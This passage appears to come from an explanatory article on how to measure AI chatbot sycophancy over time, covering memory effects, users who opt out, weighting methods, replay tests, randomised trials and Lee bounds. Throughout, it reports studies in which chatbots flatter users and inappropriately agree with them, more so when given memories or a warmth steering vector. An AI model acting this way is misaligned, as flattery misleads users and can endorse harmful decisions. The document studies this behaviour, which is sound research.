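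Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta reached a similar conclusion with newer models, though the average effect was much smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written for synthetic users and counted inappropriate agreement, or failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised the rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 3.9 points.

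The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The set also included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and the wide range makes it hard to predict how the rate would change for those.

Other tests also found that memory increases sycophancy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, reported that user profiles and retrieved memories worsened sycophancy scores by an average of 61.7% across 13 models. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, placed a misleading memory before factual questions and found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

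OpenAI was more cautious in its second explanation of the GPT-4o episode, in May 2025. It wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. The experiments are compatible with this. If memory raised flattery by 30 percentage points in chats about personal conflicts but had no effect elsewhere, and those chats made up 3% of the total, the overall rate would rise by only 0.9 points.

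However, the lack of evidence for a broad increase is not strong evidence against one. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its checks before release had not included specific evaluations of sycophancy. It also didn't say what it had compared. If it compared users with memory on to users with it off, differences between the two groups could have hidden or exaggerated memory's effect.

### Who switches memory off

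A ChatGPT user who dislikes being mirrored can switch memory off, use temporary chats or leave. Any of these removes the user's later chats from a log that covers only ordinary conversations with memory on. Temporary chats may be missing from other logs too. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they stay out of the user's history and out of model training, and the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Someone who takes only sensitive questions to temporary chats still appears in the log as a returning user, but the log contains only their other questions, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets.

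Temporary chats can now draw on existing memories too, if the user chooses the personalised version. Researchers who wanted to repeat the ChatGPT audit by Kirgis and colleagues would have to choose the unpersonalised one.

People who keep memory on may get more flattery for reasons unrelated to memory. In the Meta study, even without a profile, models inappropriately agreed with 34% of messages signalling that the user didn't welcome disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. If people who welcome disagreement are also more likely to switch memory off, the two groups will get different amounts of flattery even if memory has no effect.

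For example, suppose that 500 people get flattery in 30% of their chats because of how they ask, and another 500 get it in 10%. Memory has no effect on either group. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second switch it off, the flattery rate is 22% among people with memory on and 14% among people with it off. Memory seems to add 8 points, but the gap exists only because the two groups switched it off at different rates. For the same reason, the rate in the memory-on log rises to 22%, from 20% before anyone opted out.

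Many people may avoid memory for reasons that have little to do with flattery. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews about disclosing a disability to AI assistants. Some participants used temporary chats or separate memory files for each project to manage what an assistant knew about them. One said they might be more willing to use memory if they could see what the assistant would save. If most people who opt out do so for privacy, the chats missing from a memory-on log may differ from the logged ones more in topic than in how users feel about flattery.

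There seem to be no published figures on how many people switch memory off, or who they are. The closest evidence is that 15 of the 80 ChatGPT users who donated data to a study by Dash and colleagues had no memory entries. These people may have switched memory off, or ChatGPT may have found nothing to save. The study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so the sample excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT, disliked its memory and soon left.

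### When flattery affects the memory setting

A developer can record each user's memory setting every month. A regression of flattery on whether memory was on, holding the previous month's flattery constant, fails if memory and flattery affect each other in turn. For example, memory may increase flattery in January, the flattery may lead some people to switch memory off, and the new setting may then affect flattery in February.

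Suppose a developer gives memory to a random half of 2,000 new users. In the first month, 600 of the 1,000 users with memory get heavy flattery, compared with 200 of the 1,000 without it. In the second month, the baseline rate of flattery is 10% of chats. Memory adds 10 percentage points, and heavy flattery in the first month adds 20, because it encourages people to bring up more personal matters.

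After the first month, half of the heavily flattered users with memory switch it off, and so do a tenth of the others. Nobody switches it on. The table covers the 1,000 people who started with memory switched on.

| Flattery in first month | Users | Users who keep memory on | Their flattery rate in second month | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 600 | 300 | 40% | 2 |
| Light | 400 | 360 | 20% | 1.11 |

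If all 1,000 people had kept memory on, their rate in the second month would have been 32%. The rate among people who never had memory is 14%, so two months of memory add 18 points. But the 660 people who kept it on have an average rate of 29%, which is only 15 points higher than the group that never had memory.

Holding first-month flattery constant makes the estimate worse. Among people who got heavy flattery, the second-month rates are 40% with memory and 30% without. Among the rest, the rates are 20% and 10%. The regression therefore gives an effect of 10 points and misses the other 8, which arise because memory caused more people to get heavy flattery in the first month.

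The same adjustment can produce an effect where none exists. Someone who got heavy flattery with memory off probably wanted reassurance more than someone whose heavy flattery came partly from memory. If that desire also increases flattery in the second month, comparing the two people will partly measure how much they wanted reassurance. User fixed effects would remove the desire if it were constant, but they wrongly assume here that an unusually flattering month doesn't influence later settings.

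Epidemiologists developed marginal structural models for a similar problem in medicine, where doctors adjust a treatment as the patient's condition changes and the treatment itself affects that condition. The method applies inverse probability weighting to the memory setting instead of holding past flattery constant. In the example, heavily flattered users had a 50% chance of keeping memory on and the others had a 90% chance. The 300 heavily flattered users who kept it on therefore count double, to represent the original 600, and the 360 others who did so count 1.11 times, to represent the original 400. Their weighted average is 32%. Comparing this with 14% gives the correct effect of 18 points.

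Over several months, the analyst calculates a ratio for each month and multiplies the ratios together:

*monthly ratio = P(setting, given earlier settings) ÷ P(setting, given earlier settings, past flattery and other history)*

The numerator keeps the weights from becoming unnecessarily large. The analyst then regresses flattery on the history of memory settings in the weighted data. If people also leave the product, each weight needs another factor for the probability of staying.

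This works only if the log contains everything that influences both the memory setting and later flattery, and if the analyst estimates the probabilities correctly. The first condition fails if a user switches memory off because of something ChatGPT wrote in a chat she then deleted, and asks blunter questions from then on.

Weighting requires that, for each kind of history, some users have memory on and others have it off. If everyone who asks ChatGPT to stop complimenting them also disables memory, an analyst cannot use weighting to estimate how memory would have affected them. "Memory on" must also mean the same thing throughout the study period. ChatGPT's memory now covers past chats as well as saved memories, and users can turn off either one, so the analyst may need to treat them as separate settings.

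### Replaying the same prompts with old and new memories

A replay test could measure the effect of stored memory without a model of why people change their settings. The test described below is a proposal, although earlier studies have carried out parts of it.

The developer would take a random sample of everyone who signed up in one month, including people who later left. With their permission, it would keep a copy of each person's memory from one month after sign-up and another from six months after, or from the last day of use for those who left sooner. It would then run the same prompts through one version of the model with the early memory, the late memory and no memory. It would run each prompt several times, because answers vary by chance, and would use the same classifier for all the replies.

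Without memory, the model receives exactly the same text for every user, so a single set of runs can serve as everyone's baseline. Any other difference between users or dates must come from what was in memory, apart from chance. The results might look like this:

| Users | No memory | Early memory | Late memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed for six months | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Left earlier | 20% | 24% | 26% |

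In this invented example, the rate rises by 8 points between the early and late memories of people who stayed, and by 2 points for people who left. If half of the cohort stayed, the average increase is 5 points, but an analyst who had data only on returning users would report 8. Some of the gap could arise because people who left had less time to build up memories, so the developer should also compare the two groups after the same length of use.

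A replay test can't measure changes in what users ask, because it uses the same prompts both times. If a user began asking about her marriage in her sixth month of using ChatGPT, the replay would reflect this only through what ChatGPT had stored about it. The test also leaves out the effects of model updates, unless the developer repeats it with older versions.

Sycophancy fell sharply when Pulipaka and colleagues swapped users' memories, so replay prompts unrelated to a person's memories would probably understate the effect on that person's real chats. Prompts covering work, health, relationships and beliefs would reduce this problem. Even then, subtracting the increase in a replay test from the increase in the log would not be enough to show how much came from changing requests.

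Jain and colleagues have used fixed prompts to compare a memory profile with no memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came closer to ordinary use by having 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. The answers varied much more than when the researchers repeatedly gave the models the same prompts without any user's context. For example, when asked for companies the user might like, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time without context and 35% in people's accounts.

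Neither study compared an early memory with a late one. Wang and colleagues also told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who began their survey finished it, and some dropped out because they didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account, so people who are wary of personalisation were probably under-represented.

A replay test would have to include users who switch memory off, but their memories may soon be deleted. OpenAI says that when someone stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, the company schedules the information remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. The developer would therefore need permission to keep copies before it knew who would opt out, and people who dislike memory may be the most likely to refuse.

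Outside researchers might be able to rebuild some memories from donated data. Dash and colleagues found saved memories in files people had requested from OpenAI under European privacy law, and traced each one to the message that triggered it. Since the files contain message dates, researchers could work out roughly what ChatGPT had saved by a given day. People who no longer use ChatGPT could donate their files too, if OpenAI still had their data.

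## Randomised trials of flattering chatbots over several weeks

People who dislike a chatbot's flattery can switch off its memory, ask it to be blunter or leave, so in ordinary logs a person's taste affects how much flattery they get. A randomised trial instead assigns people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot at random, so both groups will have about the same share of people who enjoy praise, and of people with any other trait, measured or not. Later differences between the full groups must then come from the chatbots or from chance.

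But as in the earlier A/B test example, random assignment doesn't determine who stays, so the people who finish in each group may no longer be comparable.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues, who also ran the experiment in which people chose among three chatbots, followed people for three weeks, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked them about returning immediately after a single exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the census in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o.

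People in the AI arms had four conversations a week, 12 in all, and chose a topic each time from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval of these could do harm. People without a chatbot only answered surveys at the start and end.

The table compares the sycophantic arm with the neutral one. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

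| Outcome | Result in the sycophantic arm | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice over the AI | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 in the neutral arm | 0.20 |
| How much better understood people felt by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points, against 0.56 in the neutral arm | 0.25 |
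| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These are small effects, but they appeared within three weeks and the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, not a hostile one.

People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the sessions went on, and the rise was steeper than with the neutral one. The model stayed the same, the topics came from a fixed list, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise probably came from people getting used to the chatbot. It could also have come partly from people who felt misunderstood dropping out, but the analysis allowed for each person's starting level and most people finished. The trial can't show whether flattery itself increases over time, because the researchers set its level.

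### Who finished

Ibrahim and colleagues reported attrition of 15.7% in the AI arms and 10% in the arm without a chatbot, with no significant difference across conditions (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36). However, the test seems to have compared only three groups, presumably the three AI arms, and left out the arm without a chatbot. A chi-squared test of dropout across three groups has two degrees of freedom, for which a χ² of 2.05 gives p = 0.36. With all four groups, it would have three degrees of freedom, and the same χ² would give p = 0.56.

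The size of the statistic supports this reading. If the four arms were equally large, the gap between 15.7% and 10% alone would give a χ² of about 7 (p ≈ 0.01), and a test of all four arms would give at least as large a χ². So attrition probably differed between people with and without a chatbot.

However, the two percentages define finishing differently. People in the AI arms had to complete all 12 sessions, while people without a chatbot had to complete only two surveys. Someone who skipped the ninth conversation but answered the final survey would count as a dropout, so the true gap in missing outcomes may be smaller than 5.7 points.

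The arm without a chatbot also plays no part in the comparison of sycophantic and neutral chatbots. For that comparison, it matters whether dropout differed between those two arms, but the main article gives only one dropout figure for all the AI arms together. If the three arms were the same size, the χ² value implies that the highest and lowest dropout rates were roughly 3.5 to 4 percentage points apart. The sycophantic and neutral arms may have differed by that much or hardly at all.

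### Lee bounds

The Heckman correction that Zhang and colleagues used in their Character.AI survey works best with a variable that affects who answers but not what they answer. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method that doesn't need such a variable. He studied Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Eligibility was assigned at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. Lee therefore trimmed the group with more observed outcomes until the two groups were comparable.

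Here is how it would work with the attrition figures from the sycophancy trial, taking them at face value. Out of every 1,000 people in each arm, 900 finish without a chatbot and 843 finish with one. The share to trim from the arm without a chatbot is

*(share observed without a chatbot − share observed with one) ÷ share observed without a chatbot = (90 − 84.3) ÷ 90 = 6.3%*

The method assumes that everyone who would finish with a chatbot would also finish without one. This is plausible, since two surveys are much less work than 12 conversations. If it holds, all 843 finishers in the AI arms would have finished in either arm. Because assignment was random, the finishers in the arm without a chatbot should include about 843 people of the same kind, plus 57 who finished only because they didn't have to chat.

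Nobody can tell which 57 they are, but at the extremes they are the 57 highest or the 57 lowest scorers. As an invented example, suppose satisfaction with social life, on a scale from 1 to 7, averages 4.5 among finishers with a chatbot and 4.7 among those without, a simple difference of −0.20. Suppose also that the scores have a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1. Removing the 57 highest scores from the arm without a chatbot lowers its average to 4.57, which shrinks the difference to −0.07. Removing the 57 lowest instead raises its average to 4.83, which widens the difference to −0.33. Apart from sampling error, the effect must lie between these two differences.

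Lee proved that no narrower range is valid without further assumptions. The table compares his bounds with those from two methods that assume less, using the same invented scores.

| Method | People the result describes | Range of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every missing score with 1 or 7 | Everyone assigned | −0.98 to +0.56 |
| Trim both arms, allowing the chatbot to keep some people and drive away others | People who would finish in either arm | −0.74 to +0.34 |
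| Lee bounds | People who would finish in either arm | −0.33 to −0.07 |

In the Job Corps data, about 61% of people offered the programme had a wage after four years, against 57% of those not offered it, so Lee dropped 6.8% of the wage earners in the first group. The resulting estimates ranged from a 2% fall in wages to a 10% rise. Replacing the missing wages with extreme values gave a range from halving wages to more than doubling them.

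Lee bounds are much less informative when attrition differs greatly between groups. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to trim 29.3% of the control group for one of its tasks. The estimated effect was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90.

### When flattery keeps some people and drives away others

The trimming relies on monotonicity, the assumption that assignment doesn't make some people more likely to be observed and others less likely. Lee notes that this assumption is fundamentally untestable with data on assignment, outcomes and attrition.

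Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption when comparing a chatbot with no chatbot, but doubtful when comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Praise could persuade 50 people in 1,000 to finish who would otherwise have quit, and annoy 50 others into quitting. Both arms would then have the same completion rate, and Lee's formula would trim nobody, even though 50 finishers in each arm would have quit in the other. When completion rates are equal, Lee suggests comparing the finishers' initial traits. If people who enjoy praise are more common among finishers in the sycophantic arm, monotonicity has failed. If the traits match, it may still have failed, because the finishers could differ in traits the first survey didn't measure.

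Even if monotonicity holds, a difference in dropout could affect the trial's main results. If dropout differed by 4 percentage points between the sycophantic and neutral arms, a researcher would trim nearly 5% of the arm with less dropout, which could move its average by about 0.1 standard deviations. The estimated effect on social satisfaction would then change from 0.2 to a range of 0.1 to 0.3. The effect would keep its direction, but with about 340 people per arm, an effect of 0.1 could arise by chance.

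Researchers can also weaken the monotonicity assumption. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, replaced it with a probabilistic version and added an assumption about the shape of the outcome's distribution to keep the bounds narrow. Lee showed that trimming separately within groups of people with similar initial traits can narrow the bounds and never widens them. In a chatbot trial, researchers could group people by how much they liked praise before the trial started.

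### People who would stay under either condition

Lee bounds describe only people whose outcomes the researcher would see in both arms. No data exist on how the 57 in every 1,000 who finish only without a chatbot would feel after three weeks of using one. The 100 who would not finish in either arm have no final outcomes. The remaining 843 would finish in both, and they are the only people for whom random assignment gives researchers comparable groups. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) lists several names for such people, including "always-observed" and "survivors".

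This group is useful for studying apparent drift because changes in who stays don't contribute to an effect measured within it. But it can be a small and unusual share of the people who signed up. In the earlier hypothetical A/B test of two ChatGPT versions, 322 of 1,000 people given the more flattering version were still active after four weeks, compared with 240 of 1,000 given the old one. Lee's formula would trim about a quarter of the people still using the flattering version. However, monotonicity would not hold, because that version kept more of the people who liked flattery and fewer of the others.

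The method that trims both arms wouldn't help either. It works only if the shares observed in the two arms add up to more than 100%, as 90% and 84.3% do. With 32% and 24%, there may be nobody who would have stayed under both versions, so the data put no limits on the effect. This is a strong reason to prefer trials with little attrition to ordinary product tests when the outcome exists only for people who stay.

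### Four weeks at five levels of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with less attrition. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the census, to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and the other half politics.

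The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five levels, from cold and formal to intensely friendly, with about 400 people at each. They designed the vector to make the model act as if it wanted a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotion or claiming to have experiences of its own. In separate tests, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial is relevant to flattery too.

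Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91.2% reached the final session. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in attrition between arms, and weighting people by their probability of staying didn't change the results. Lee's method can also handle several levels of treatment. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* explains that, under a suitable form of monotonicity, the share of people who would stay at every level equals the lowest completion rate at any level. Because attrition was low and similar across arms, the method would trim little of the data.

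People with the two warmer versions scored 6.0 points higher out of 100 on sadness that the week's conversations were over than people with the two colder ones. They also scored 5.8 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future (95% CI 3.2 to 8.5). Both effects peaked at the moderately warm level. If people return to chatbots in the same pattern, a log would gradually fill with people who get moderate warmth rather than the most.

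In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. But the increase came mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. A commercial chatbot has no such final week, so its users might not show the same rise.

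In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. Warmth had no significant effect on their interest in future companionship. This suggests that the effect needs repeated use, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The result is also a reason to be cautious about A/B tests that last only a few days.

### Counting everyone as assigned

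Some people stop using their assigned chatbot but still answer the final survey. An intention-to-treat analysis counts them in their original arm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people assigned a flattering chatbot stop using it after a week. Excluding them would remove the people who probably liked it least, so the analysis includes them and measures the effect of being offered the chatbot, including the effect of giving it up.

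Intention-to-treat analysis determines who is counted, but answers from people who skipped the final survey are still missing. Ibrahim and colleagues followed intention-to-treat principles and handled the missing answers with full-information maximum likelihood, which fits the statistical model to every answer a person did give. This uses more of the data than dropping incomplete cases, but it assumes that the answers are missing at random.

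In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block the assistants' websites. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). The researchers point out that trials which introduce people to AI can study only new adopters, whereas theirs studied people who already used it for at least 15 minutes a day.

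Of the people assigned to stop for 14 days, 85.9% answered the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those assigned to stop for one day. The difference may be due to the bonus for complying, which was $80 in the first group and $5.71 in the second. Among those in the 14-day group who answered, 81% had stopped for the full 14 days. The intention-to-treat analysis includes those who hadn't, so it estimates the effect of being asked to stop, which is probably smaller than the effect of actually stopping.

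Lee's method would trim 13.6% of the 14-day group. If the difference in the final survey was also 0.10 and the answers followed a bell curve, the bounds would run from a reduction in loneliness of about 0.35 standard deviations to an increase of 0.15. A researcher could probably narrow these bounds by trimming within groups that were equally lonely in the first survey. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted people by their probability of staying. Still, this result depends more on assumptions about people who dropped out than the steering-vector trial's results do.

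The benefit was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which the researchers suggest is because the chatbot had become a bigger part of these users' routines. But survivorship bias could also explain the difference, as with the older Claude accounts, and assigning the break at random doesn't rule that out.

### A/B tests in which the new version drives people away

Companies have a similar problem with churn, their word for users leaving a product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that adds advertisements between programmes. People click on them at first, then learn to ignore them, and some get annoyed and leave. An average over active users would miss these departures.

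Simionato and colleagues therefore estimate two quantities from the same test. The first is the long-term difference in clicks among people who are still active. The second is the difference in remaining lifetime value, which counts people who left as zero:

*difference in lifetime value = sum over all future days of (clicks per active user × share still active) with the new version − the same sum with the old version*

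People join such a test on different days. On the tenth day, those who joined on the first day have had nine days to get used to the new version, and those who joined on the sixth have had four. Several entry cohorts can therefore provide estimates of the effect of four days' experience. The method averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and fits curves to project clicks and retention beyond the end of the test.

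The researchers tried this on two weeks of real click data from 41,768 users, with artificial effects added. In one set of simulations, the new version appeared to raise clicks by 0.32 in the first week. The estimated long-term effect among active users was only 0.02, and the estimated change in lifetime value was −0.70. A company that looked only at active users would have introduced a feature that reduced lifetime value.

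For flattery, the second quantity would be the number of chats with flattery per person who signed up, which a developer needs to estimate people's total exposure. In the example of the thousand users, the share of chats with flattery rises from 19% to 35% in six months. But if each active user has one chat a month, the number of chats with flattery falls from 190 to 67, because most people have left.

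Neither quantity isolates change within users. Lifetime value is designed to combine changes in behaviour with departures. The long-term effect among active users is unaffected by who leaves only if the same kinds of people stay with both versions. The simulations specified how many people left over time but didn't make leaving depend on how much people clicked, so they don't test what happens when taste determines who stays, as it probably would with a flattering chatbot.

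### Paid sessions and voluntary return

Trials keep attrition low partly by paying people to come back. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, and Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks. Bored participants therefore had a reason to return that ordinary users don't have. These trials can estimate how flattery affects people who keep using a chatbot, but not how strongly it affects whether people keep using it, which is the effect that changes the mix of people in a log.

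*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, shows how much paid use can differ from voluntary use. It assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants received bonuses for regular use and were warned that they might have to leave the study if they took part on fewer than four days a week. In both groups, the people who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covered only the 155 people who finished and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

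Four weeks after the payments ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had used it again, and six were still using it. Of the 65 word-game players who answered, 40 had kept playing. The two groups had participated at nearly the same rate while they were paid, so this large difference in how much people wanted to continue had not been visible.

Kirk and colleagues measured one voluntary act. At the end of the trial, people could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, most often to the moderately warm version. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warmer versions as a group than to the colder ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Saying goodbye once is weak evidence about who would have come back the following month.

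Assigning exposure lets a trial isolate within-user change, which is a good reply to the criticism that paid sessions are artificial. Imagine 100 people who each initially rate a warm chatbot 70 out of 100. Half of them tire of it and lower their rating to 50, while the other half still rate it 70. If payment keeps everyone in the trial, the average falls by 10 points, which is the true average change. In a product, 40 of the people who tired of it might leave, and the average among the remaining 60 would fall by only about 3 points. For this reason, the decline in enjoyment that Kirk and colleagues found could be hard to see in an ordinary log.

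The trial measures the effect of a schedule that the researchers chose. Someone who would have stopped after two conversations has 12, and someone who would have talked for three hours a night is limited to ten minutes. To predict what happens in a product, researchers also need to know how much each kind of person would choose to use the chatbot.

They could measure this by tracking people after the payments stop. Zhao and colleagues did so after their 14-day break, when people could use ChatGPT freely again. In a survey two weeks later, people who had taken the long break reported spending less time on AI than the others did. But the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in the number of messages or the time spent. A trial of flattery should therefore collect usage records rather than rely on what people remember.

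A more complete trial would randomise payment as well as flattery. Researchers would assign people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then pay a random half of each group to attend scheduled sessions and let the other half use the chatbot whenever they liked. The scheduled halves would show how each chatbot changes its users. The voluntary halves would show who returns, and how far the average among returning users differs from the average in the scheduled halves. Payment itself could cause some of that difference, since people may talk differently, and at different lengths, when they are paid for a session. Researchers could reduce this problem by paying the voluntary halves the same amount to answer surveys, whether or not they used the chatbot.
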